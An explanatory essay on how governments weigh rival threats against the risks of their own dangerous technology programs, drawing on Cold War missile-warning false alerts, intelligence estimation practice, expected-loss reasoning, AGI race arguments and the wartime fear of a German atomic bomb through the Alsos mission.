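# Overestimating rivals and underestimating one's own risks in dangerous technology programs

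## How estimates of a rival and of one's own program enter a decision

A government that builds a dangerous technology has two kinds of harm to weigh. The rival threat is the expected harm from a rival getting the technology first or using it. The own-program risk is the chance that the government's own weapons, systems or research will cause a catastrophe through an accident, an error or a loss of control. Officials can easily end up acting on thin evidence about the rival while asking for far better evidence of a danger at home. They seem to have done so several times in the history of nuclear weapons.

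In January 1980, for example, the U.S. Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, warned Congress that Soviet missiles would soon be numerous and accurate enough to threaten most American missiles in their silos. "For planning purposes", Brown wrote in the *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1981* (1980), the country had to assume that a surprise attack could destroy its whole land-based missile force. The passage, which *Insuring Survivability* (1980) quotes, describes what Soviet missiles would be able to do but gives no odds. Even so, a U.S. Senate hearing on that year's budget dealt with requests for $1.5 billion for a new missile, the MX, and with a plan for basing it that might cost $20 billion.

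In the summer of 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater looked into a run of false alerts in the American warning system. They reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the bomber command's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack. Sometimes the indication came from a fault in American computers or communications equipment. Spokesmen for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the warning center, thought this might happen two or three times a year, but they could only guess because nobody had kept records before June 1980.

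The comparison is a little unfair, since a country can sensibly guard against an attack it thinks unlikely, and the bombers had a good reason to move early. But aircrews ran to their planes at even a faint sign of a Soviet attack, while nobody yet kept a log of the false signs the equipment was known to produce.

### Missiles, warning systems and alert forces

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, carries a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Hart and Goldwater put the flight from the Soviet Union at about 30 minutes, and less for a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, so nuclear warning has to work within that time.

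An early-warning system is the set of sensors, computers and command posts meant to detect an attack within those minutes. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars on the ground track the missile itself. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the radars can do this only once the missile has climbed above the curve of the Earth, so they usually detect it later. Since heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, each sensor can be used to check the other.

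Other things besides missiles give off heat. Making the satellites less sensitive reduces false detections but raises the risk of missing a launch. From January 1979 to June 1980, the American command posts held 3,703 conferences that Hart and Goldwater class as routine, over a physical event that a sensor had picked up or a change in the sensors. They held another 147 over detections that might have meant a threat to North America. Four events in 1979 and 1980 led to conferences at the next level, which includes people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever convened a conference at the last level, which includes the president.

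An alert force is the part of the arsenal that stands ready to move at once. Bomber crews on alert wait close to their aircraft so that they can take off before the first warheads land. In a memo to President Carter, published by the National Security Archive, Brown explained that the bombers therefore have to go to a higher state of alert on any missile warning, however unlikely. Hart and Goldwater agreed that this was prudent and pointed out that starting the engines is many decisions away from an attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the steps taken after the false alerts of June 1980 "routine actions". Missiles in silos may also be lost if they wait, but nobody can call them back after launch. Launch on warning (firing when the sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed) is therefore a far more dangerous policy than scrambling bombers.

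### Where knowledge of a rival comes from

Sherman Kent, who for many years led the CIA office that wrote its most important estimates, liked to explain the work with the example of an airfield. A reconnaissance plane photographs a new runway, and the analyst reports as fact that it is 10,000 feet long. The analyst then judges, with perhaps 90 percent confidence, that the field is military, because of the aircraft parked there. That question has a definite answer, even if the analyst can't be sure of it. Finally, the analyst says that the rival could lengthen the runway and probably will. There may be no answer to know yet, because the rival may not have decided. Kent observed in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the most important passages in intelligence are mostly judgments, because other governments most closely guard the facts that analysts most want.

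A photograph can help show what a rival could do, but forecasting what it will do also requires judging its intentions. Military officers had long listed enemy capabilities for their commanders, and the CIA adopted the practice in its early years. Abbot Smith, a colleague of Kent's, defined a capability for national use in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* as a course of action within a foreign nation's power that would affect American security if the nation carried it out. He insisted that a list of capabilities was not a prediction. In his example, Britain could conquer Iceland, but no one needed to plan for it.

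It matters a great deal how an analyst gets from what a rival could do to what it will do, but military tradition discouraged the attempt. According to Smith, strict doctrine forbade intelligence officers to leave out any important enemy capability merely because the enemy was unlikely to use it. Some teachers went further and held that commanders should prepare for every capability on the list as though the enemy were sure to use it. Smith doubted that any competent commander had ever worked that way. National estimates had to leave things out, if only to stay readable. Analysts omitted actions they thought would not serve the rival's purposes, would go against its deepest political habits, or would cost it too much. Smith warned that such guesses about another government's thinking are much harder to establish than physical limits.

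According to Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American officials never squarely asked whether policy should aim at the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. Analysts often decided for themselves, hedging toward the most plausible worst case. They reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance.

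The American system brings all this together in the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgment on a question. The procedure has changed little in outline since 1950. Officials fix the terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, the agencies argue over it, and the agency heads approve a final text. It then goes to the president, senior policymakers and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the intelligence committees of Congress. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* puts the normal time at several months to more than a year.

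As Kent (1976) explains in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate*, the estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, and the other intelligence chiefs could argue with the Director but not outvote him. If they still disagreed, they could say so in a footnote. (Since 2005 the Director of National Intelligence has had the final word.) President Eisenhower took the footnotes seriously. When an Air Force general interrupted a briefing to object to a finding on Soviet forces, Eisenhower asked whether the objection was in a footnote. It was not, so he sent the whole paper back for the agencies to consider the objection. No other agency sided with the general, and his objection was added as a footnote.

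*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an August 1960 estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows how much can depend on those notes. Its drafters admitted that they had too little direct evidence to establish the scale and pace of Soviet ICBM production. They relied instead on arguments about Soviet strategy and factory practice, and sketched three possible programs. The largest had three and a half times as many launchers by mid-1963 as the smallest. The agencies could not agree on which to believe, and each recorded its own choice. Readers who wanted a single number could use the Director's, or an agency's if they preferred it.

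An NIE also covers only foreign developments and does not compare them with American forces and plans, as the Congressional Research Service explains. In Smith's day, superiors warned analysts not to do intelligence work on their own government's policy and did not show them American war plans. So an estimate could describe what Soviet forces might do in Europe without covering how they would fare against the opposing troops. Policymakers who needed that comparison sometimes had to make it themselves, "off the cuff", as Smith puts it.

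Secrecy about a country's own forces can mislead its decision-makers as badly as a rival's secrecy. Before the Gulf War of 1991, intelligence assessments led several senators to expect at least six months of fighting and heavy casualties, but the ground war took days. A former staff member complained that the Senate Intelligence Committee had never received an assessment comparing American and Iraqi forces, and had not known that stealth aircraft would take part.

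### Where knowledge of one's own program comes from

An organization should be able to learn about its own program more easily than about a rival's. But if a catastrophe has never happened, the organization has no past cases to count and must estimate the probability from indirect evidence. Engineers work out which parts could fail and what would follow, and investigators write up smaller accidents. Safety reviewers use both to decide whether the system is good enough. In most programs, these people work for the organization that runs the program or for its suppliers.

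The investigations of the June 1980 failure followed this pattern. Honeywell, which had supplied computers for the warning system, audited its own equipment. Ford Aerospace, which had written software for the communications segment where the fault lay, analyzed the failure with help from NORAD's engineers. The Air Force's Inspector General led a senior panel that reviewed how the service organized and supported missile warning, and every member Hart and Goldwater list came from Air Force commands or headquarters. Outsiders did some of the technical work, including a private laboratory in Colorado and a laboratory at MIT.

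It makes some sense for the people who built a machine to study its risks, because they understand it best and much of what they know is secret. But they can only study what somebody has chosen to record. Until the false alerts, NORAD's command post had no display of what its own computers were sending to the other command posts, so its officers could not see the error being sent.

Outside auditors can help by reading the evidence independently, but they add little new evidence when they rely heavily on what the program tells them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had already issued three reports touching on the NORAD system since 1978. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that some of the needs GAO had described earlier, including an independent supply of electricity, were still unmet. However, the auditors were short of time and drew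 heavily on NORAD's own documents and its official answers to their questions.

Investigators can reach different verdicts on false alarms. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alerts had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because trained people had recognized the error. GAO's auditors thought that the recent false warnings, as a group, had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, said that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes him as saying that the "complacency" in handling them was disturbing. The investigators did not seriously disagree about which part had failed. They differed over how to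 judge a near-miss, an event that could have led to a catastrophe and did not. One can read it as proof that the safeguards work or as a sign of how often they are needed.

### Probability, loss and expected loss

To compare a rival threat with an own-program risk, one needs a common scale. The usual one has two parts. The probability is how likely an event is, from 0 to 100 percent, and the loss is the harm it would do. Multiplying them gives the expected loss, which is the average harm one would see if the same situation came up a great many times:

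expected loss = probability × loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 1 percent chance that a rival will get a new weapon first and kill a million people with it, an expected loss of 10,000 lives. The government's own program has a 2 percent chance of an accident that would kill 500,000, which is also an expected loss of 10,000. A crash program would halve the rival's chance, saving 5,000 lives on average, but the haste would double the chance of an accident, adding 10,000 expected deaths. The crash program is therefore a bad idea, but an official who leaves out the accident because nobody has proved it could happen will see only the 5,000 lives saved and approve it.

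This calculation does not always favor caution at home. If the rival's chance had been 10 percent, halving it would have saved 50,000 lives and the crash program would have been the right choice.

Real decisions rarely come with such numbers. In 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and Kent later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, a fourfold difference in the expected loss. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now gives American analysts a fixed vocabulary in which "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 percent and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. Analysts must also separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence, since they can be very confident that a chance is small.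 Kent thought the honest course was sometimes to call an event possible without giving odds. "Uncomfortably close" is a looser judgment, and it is hard to compare with an estimate expressed, even roughly, as a percentage.

The insurance argument that Garthoff reports also leaves out part of the expected loss from overestimating a rival. If overestimating costs only money, leaning toward the worst case is often sensible. But the money buys weapons, which can go off by accident or be fired on a false alarm, and the expected loss has to include that own-program risk.

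*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that American experts have twice sprinted by mistake, once against a German atomic bomb and once over a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Each sprint was a crash program against a rival effort that did not exist or was far smaller than the experts believed. The article also grants that some sprints are justified. Because a rival hides its work and may intend harm, perhaps a government is justified in acting on weaker evidence about the rival than about its own engineers. Do governments hold the risks from a rival and the risks from their own program to the same standard of evidence, and should they?

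## The double standard stated as a decision rule

It is easier to tell whether a government holds both risks to the same standard if one writes out the usual case for speeding up a dangerous program. The case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival may get the technology first.
2. That would be a catastrophe.
3. Speeding up our own program makes it less likely.
4. Speeding up adds less risk than it takes away.
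5. So we should speed up.

The logic is mostly sound, so anyone with good reason to believe all four premises should probably speed up. What matters is how people come to believe them.

The first premise is hard to deny because it is only about what may happen. A rival with good scientists and enough money may get almost anything first, so officials accept the premise because it is possible. For the fourth premise, they tend to ask whether anyone has proved that their own program is dangerous. Usually nobody has, since the catastrophe has never happened, and they take the lack of proof as a reason to think the added risk is small. The double standard is to accept a rival threat on weaker evidence, or at a lower probability, than one would require before acting on a risk from one's own program. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* similarly criticizes American security policy in general, arguing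 that officials justify spending by the worst case and ignore both what is probable and what the defenses cost.

The word "may" also causes a problem in the fourth premise, which compares two amounts of risk. Knowing only that a rival may be first is not enough to make that comparison, because the chance could be one in ten thousand or one in two.

The case for racing to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work), has a similar gap. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct it from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, a country's safety depends on who that is, and some other country is racing or probably will. None of the four covers the risk of a catastrophe in one's own program. Many supporters of racing admit this danger,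 and some reply that researchers need more capable systems to learn how to keep AI under control, so slowing down would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the pace, safety researchers get only half as long with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Neither argument establishes how much risk a race would add, but both address the risk from one's own program.

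People sometimes dismiss a danger because they cannot picture it. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if nobody can yet conceive of it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think Fearon uses this as a reason to discount the threat. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the danger is probable.

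Governments sometimes act on unproved dangers. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger versions require people who want to do something risky to show first that it is safe. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, point out that the U.S. government had often criticized the principle in disputes over beef hormones, genetically modified food and climate change. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration used much the same reasoning as the principle to argue for striking enemies before they became an imminent threat. In the 1990s the United States and the UN Security Council had needed to find evidence of Iraqi weapons before they could justify further action. By 2003 American and British officials held that Saddam Hussein had to show that Iraq had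 none.

Taking precautions against both dangers does not cure the double standard, because precaution against the rival means speeding up and precaution against an accident means slowing down. Tony Blair ran into this problem in a March 2004 speech defending the Iraq war, in which he argued for taking precautions against a terrorist disaster but also said that this was "not a time to err on the side of caution". Runciman (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle*, called this a double standard and complained that such an argument could justify anything.

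### Comparing changes in probability

Officials need to compare how much each probability would change. Leaving money aside, they should accelerate if

(fall in the probability that the rival is first × loss if it is) > (rise in the probability of an own-program catastrophe × loss if it happens)

Stern and Wiener recommend something close to this for counterterrorism. They want officials to weigh the "full portfolio" of risks, including those a measure would increase as well as those it would reduce.

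In an invented case, the two losses are equally bad, so only the probabilities matter. Acceleration lowers the rival's chance of being first from 10 percent to 6 percent, but raises the chance of a catastrophe in the government's own program from 2 percent to 5 percent. The first risk falls by 4 percentage points and the second rises by 3, so the government should accelerate. But if its analysts' estimates of the rival's chances are twice the real ones, acceleration lowers those chances only from 5 percent to 3 percent. That 2-point reduction is smaller than the 3-point increase in the risk of catastrophe, so the government should not accelerate.

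An official who compares only the sizes of the two risks will miss this. After the correction, the rival's 5 percent is still more than double the 2 percent chance of a catastrophe at home, so the rival looks like the bigger problem. It may well be, but acceleration does too little to reduce it. Even if a rival had a 60 percent chance of being first, a crash program would gain nothing if it could not change that chance.

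In this example, the verdict changes once analysts overstate the rival's chances by more than a third, so an error smaller than a factor of two is enough. Errors in the gain and the cost also multiply. If officials estimate a real gain of 2 points at twice its size and a real cost of 3 at half its size, they will compare 4 with 1.5 and think acceleration is an easy choice.

The test should also count only the reduction in the rival's chance that remains after the rival reacts. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that a bet can look worthwhile on its own but do more harm than good once other countries respond. Even a crash program that passes the test may be worse than another way of lowering the rival's chance, such as a treaty.

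According to *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a policymaker has to choose even when there are no figures to put into such a comparison. Some people think there are none for unprecedented events, and John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some events, such as a European war. But a person at a crosswalk who refuses to name the odds of a collision must still cross or wait. Similarly, an official who approves the crash program in the first example without estimating its dangers has acted as though they would rise by less than 4 points.

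Phillips-Robins also warns against relying on numbers alone when they come from multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss, and wants agencies to explain their reasons in words too. Rough comparisons can also help. Runciman observes that nobody in 2003 could know whether al-Qaida was more likely to get nuclear weapons from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan. But one could still be fairly sure that a military confrontation with Iraq carried fewer risks than one with either of the others.

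A dispute in the philosophy of science bears on what advisers should tell officials. Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments, because how sure they must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey objected that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that prominent defenders of Rudner's conclusion have failed to refute Jeffrey. Whoever is right about scientists, advisers seem better off following Jeffrey. If they report a 10 percent chance that a rival's threat is real, officials can multiply that probability by the loss they would suffer. Advisers who report only that they accept the threat as real have already chosen a standard of evidence, perhaps without noticing.

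### Threat inflation and the double standard

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as a larger, nearer or more certain threat than the available evidence supports. Thrall and Cramer (2009) define it in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. They admit that several contributors to the book find this definition imperfect.

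Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers a more detailed test, drawn up for a study of how the Bush administration won support for invading Iraq. Any one of four signs is enough:

- claims outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible
- a steady run of worst-case claims on questions that have little to do with one another
- double standards in judging intelligence that favor the worst case
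- circular reasoning

The second sign is that the analyst never reaches a reassuring answer. If the questions really are unrelated, an honest analyst should sometimes reach one. Kaufmann gives an example of circular reasoning in which officials treated Saddam Hussein's supposed hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Kaufmann's "double standards" concern evidence about a single rival, as when an analyst believes an alarming report about Iraq but picks apart a reassuring one. That is narrower than a double standard between a rival and oneself. But Kaufmann also notes that the administration dismissed the costs and risks of its own war. Officials promised a short, cheap occupation, and almost nobody challenged them before the invasion. An invasion is not a weapons program, but officials seem to have applied this broader double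 standard to it.

Threat inflation and the double standard can occur separately. If an agency honestly estimates a rival's chance of success at 10 percent, and officials then ignore the risk of an accident because nobody has proved it, they are applying a double standard without inflating the threat. Someone who believes every alarming report, whether about the rival's laboratories or their own country's, may inflate the threat while applying a single standard.

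Realists, who explain foreign policy largely by states' insecurity about one another's intentions, doubt that threat inflation is a useful charge. As Thrall and Cramer describe their view, leaders with poor information are bound to overestimate some threats, and often only hindsight reveals which ones. This makes it hard to establish what a disinterested analyst would have thought at the time. A double standard is easier to detect, because one can check whether officials were consistent without knowing how dangerous the rival really was. Officials who treat uncertainty as a reason to assume the worst about a foreign weapon should, to be consistent, treat it the same way when judging an untested reactor at home.

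Optimism about one's own side differs from the double standard. People who think highly of their own engineers will expect fewer accidents, but they should also expect those engineers to beat the rival. If officials trust their engineers to avoid accidents but doubt that they can beat the rival, there is reason to suspect a double standard.

Optimists may also have an argument for speeding up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2024 that the United States should keep a healthy lead in AI partly because it could later give up some of that lead to work on safety. If so, speeding up now might even reduce the own-program risk. Rendall and colleagues doubt this because Aschenbrenner assumes that the American government would make safety an important goal and that China would not start a war to stop the American program. An optimist could be wrong about both assumptions without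 applying a double standard.

### When different treatment is justified

A government can reasonably treat two risks differently if the losses differ. In the corrected example, acceleration lowers the chance of a rival's victory by 2 points and raises the chance of a catastrophe at home by 3. It would still be the right choice if the rival's victory were more than one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe. The same reasoning can count against acceleration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction may be substantially worse than domination by an adversary. In the original example, where acceleration lowered the chance of a rival's victory by 4 points, it would be a mistake if the catastrophe at home were more than a third worse than the rival's victory.

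It also matters whether a country could recover. A government that falls behind may be able to catch up, and one that waits for better evidence can still act later. Neither is possible after an irreversible disaster, so a government should guard against one at a lower probability than it would require for a recoverable loss. Sometimes this favors speed, for example when a rival might gain permanent control and the worst accident at home would be terrible but limited.

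Some people may rank the losses in an unusual way. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because they consider falling behind unacceptable. An official who openly judged defeat worse than extinction would not be applying a double standard, though others might object to that judgment.

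A rival's secrecy and possible hostility are good reasons to raise an estimate of the threat it poses. But once officials have raised the estimate, they cannot use the same facts again as a reason to lower the probability at which they act.

### Hard cases

Some rivals are real but overstated. Suppose analysts read poor evidence honestly and put a rival's chance at 10 percent when it is really 5 percent. If they read the evidence about accidents just as honestly, they have made a mistake but have not applied a double standard. Acceleration may even be right for a smaller threat than they thought. If acceleration raised the own-program risk by only 1 point, a gain of 2 points would be enough to justify it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on mistaken sprints makes a similar allowance for the scientists who pressed for an atomic bomb in 1942, concluding that they were right given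 what they knew about Germany then.

An official who calls the risk from their own program small may also be right. Careful reviewers might find, for example, that a faster schedule adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a disaster. If the schedule also lowers the rival's chance of winning by 2 points, it is worth adopting unless the disaster would be more than twenty times as bad as the rival's victory. But another official might give the same figure merely because nobody has complained, without anyone having examined the risk.

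Even then, rounding can do harm. According to Phillips-Robins, the U.S. Supreme Court has in some circumstances let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Rounding a tenth of a point down to zero makes no difference when the losses are equal, but it could reverse the decision if the disaster might kill everyone.

Some people make the opposite error. They accept any accident scenario because it is possible, and ask for proof that the rival has a program at all. The double standard as defined here covers only leniency toward evidence of a rival threat, but comparing the probabilities is just as good a way to detect this error. In the first example, a critic who thought acceleration would lower the rival's chance by 1 point, when it would lower it by 4, would reject a program worth having. Stern and Wiener observed that the political right tends to favor precaution in national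 security and oppose it in health and environmental policy, while the left tends to do the reverse.

### Exchanging the labels

A quick test for a double standard is to ask whether the evidence that persuaded an official about the rival would still be enough if it concerned the official's own program. Suppose an official asks for a crash program because a single defector reports that the rival has solved a hard technical problem. Would the same official slow the work at home if a single engineer, with no more support than the defector had, reported that the design might run out of control? The test also works in reverse. An official who thinks that ten years without an accident prove the program safe should also accept ten years without an attack as proof that the rival is harmless.

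Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) describes two similar exercises that Galef, a writer, recommends. In one, people ask whether they are judging others by a standard they would not apply to themselves. In 2009, when the Democratic Party was planning to abolish the filibuster, one Democrat imagined George W. Bush using a similar tactic and did not like it "one bit". In the other, people ask whether they would find a piece of evidence convincing if it supported the opposite view.

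*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) provides some experimental support for reversing the case. It reports two experiments, one on how people absorb new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Neither experiment involved weapons or intelligence reports, so one can only guess how well the method would work on officials with a program to defend. Still, the results suggest that officials should work through the reversed case in detail, because a reminder to be objective may not do much.

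An official who gives different answers after the exchange may have a good reason. Perhaps the defector was in a better position to know than the engineer, or the rival's success would be far worse than a runaway reactor. The official should then be able to say which reason applies and estimate roughly how much it changes the probability or the loss.

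## The German bomb: why the American program went on after the evidence of 1944

Between 1939 and 1942 the United States decided to build an atomic bomb, mainly out of fear that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944 it had good evidence that Germany had no bomb and would not have one in time to matter, but the work continued. Starting the program and continuing it were separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. It could have been right to start even if nobody ever properly decided whether to continue.

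### The grounds for fear

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. Within months, physicists in several countries saw that a fission chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to the United States, drafted a warning to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it in August 1939. Their evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

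There were other reasons to fear a German bomb. Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best theoretical physicists alive, and in 1940 it occupied Norway, which had the only large plant for making heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Many scientists thought Germany might be two years ahead.

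Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, thought of the bomb early in 1939 and agonized for months over whether to work on it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989 by the historian Martin Sherwin, he recalled asking his old professor in Poland, who refused to advise him but said he would not do such work himself. Rotblat decided to work on the bomb after Germany conquered Poland, hoping that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one.

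Starting the American program without proof of a German one was reasonable, because waiting would have been dangerous. The Manhattan Project, as the program became known, formally began in August 1942 and took about three years to produce its first bombs. If Germany had started in 1940, a government that waited until it was sure might never have caught up. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler's Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) compares Germany's resources with what the American project used. It concludes that Germany could not have enriched enough uranium for a bomb during the war, but might just have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a concerted effort by mid-1940. The paper puts the odds of that very low, but the loss would have been enormous, and in 1942 nobody outside Germany could be sure that the effort had not begun.

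The weak point was how the scientists judged the German program. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), they assumed, unless they had positive knowledge to the contrary, that the best German scientists were working with the support of all of German industry. That assumption was prudent in 1942, but only positive knowledge could overturn it, and such knowledge was very hard to get from inside a wartime dictatorship.

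### What Germany decided in 1942

Germany had begun early. When war broke out in September 1939, the army's weapons office took over a group of physicists called the Uranium Club. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army decided to return the uranium work to the Reich Research Council, which ran it as a small academic project. The weapons office told a conference in February 1942 that a reactor might drive ships, but that it could not yet reliably assess the prospects for an explosive. In June, Albert Speer, the minister of munitions, became convinced that trying to build an atomic bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, some 200 times the estimated wartime budget for uranium.

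Historians still argue about how hard the German physicists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, holds that they did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out in a few days in 1940 how a uranium bomb would function. Nobody in Germany did the same, so German officials never had a sound basis for a decision. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, credits the Germans with more understanding. He notes that in 1942 the weapons office estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, which was about right. But all of them agree that Germany never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required. The American program was therefore a mistaken sprint, like the later one over the missile gap.

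The Germans, by contrast, underestimated their rivals. Wellerstein observes that they did not fear an Allied bomb the way the Allies feared a German one, and according to Popp and colleagues, German intelligence apparently had no idea how many people the American plants employed.

### Whether Britain already knew

Some writers claim that the Allies could have avoided the race. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), the British knew by the summer of 1942 that the German work was still experimental. An informant at the Norwegian plant had told them that its heavy water was going only to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, not to one central site. According to the article, Britain unfortunately did not share this with the Americans, who had not yet launched the Manhattan Project.

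The informant may well have been right about the heavy water shipments, but they prove much less than that. A German spy could have sent home a similar report about the United States. Enrico Fermi was building experimental piles (early reactors) at Columbia University and then in Chicago, and by the middle of 1942 his results were roughly level with those of Heisenberg's group in Leipzig. Within a year the American work had become a huge industry. The shipments also gave no information about attempts to enrich uranium, which do not need heavy water.

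The British also did not behave as though they had settled the question. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the heavy-water equipment at the plant. In 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, told Rotblat about strange German constructions on the Channel coast and asked whether the Germans could use them to fire radioactive material at London. Rotblat worked out that the Germans could not make enough of it to do harm. The Federation of American Scientists gives a different account, in which the British learned the truth in the summer of 1943 and the Americans did not accept what little the British passed on. That account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the truth had been kept secret since 1942.

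British scientists had some mildly reassuring signs. Peierls read the German physics journals early in the war and saw no trace of a crash program. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs surveyed about six months of German papers and did not sound very alarmed. Popp and colleagues, who describe these surveys, think the Americans probably never systematically studied the German literature. This seems a better criticism than the one about British secrecy. The journals could not have proved that Germany had no program, but reading them took little effort and should have lowered the estimate somewhat.

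Even a reassuring paper could be dismissed as a possible deception. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to an intelligence officer about a German article that seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, and warned that the ignorance might be feigned. The warning was reasonable for one article, but an analyst who treated every reassuring paper as a possible fake could never have found out that the rival was harmless.

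### The Alsos mission

In the summer of 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took control of all American atomic intelligence. The project was so secret that army intelligence officers could not know what to look for in Germany. For this reason, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, approved a mission late that year, code-named Alsos. Soldiers and scientists would follow the advancing armies, seize laboratories and papers, and question physicists.

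The mission began in Italy in December 1943 and at first learned very little about Germany. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, shows that Groves and his security chief had expected this and thought of Italy as a rehearsal. After Rome fell in June 1944, American agents questioned two leading Italian physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, who suspected that a German bomb would take at least ten years. Wick also had a letter from that January in which Heisenberg indicated that his own laboratory was in a wooded part of southern Germany.

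By then Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, had become the mission's scientific chief. He knew many of the German physicists personally. He had not been told about the progress of the American bomb, so he could have revealed little if the Germans had captured him.

An advance party entered Paris on August 25 and found the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory German scientists had used during the occupation. Joliot-Curie believed the Germans had made little progress, but Goudsmit thought he had no idea what was going on in Germany. In September a mining company in Brussels told the team that more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium had gone to Germany since 1940. This evidence did not settle how far the Germans had got.

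The papers from Strasbourg were much better evidence than Joliot-Curie's guess, because they were the German physicists' own words, written to one another. The Allies took the city in late November, and Goudsmit's team went through letters and notes that von Weizsäcker, who had been a professor there, had left behind. These described a small research effort that had still not produced a working reactor. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*).

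It is harder to establish how quickly others accepted this. In a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Groves's biographer Stan Norris dates the general's change of mind to late November or early December. But people working for the project were still writing appraisals of the German work and of the Strasbourg mission in January 1945. The Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), which disputes the accepted history of the German program, lists these appraisals among its documents, but they may mean only that people were still checking. Sherwin remembered the physicist Philip Morrison saying that he kept trying until quite late to calculate whether the Germans were moving supplies around. Preston (2017) argues that the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered.

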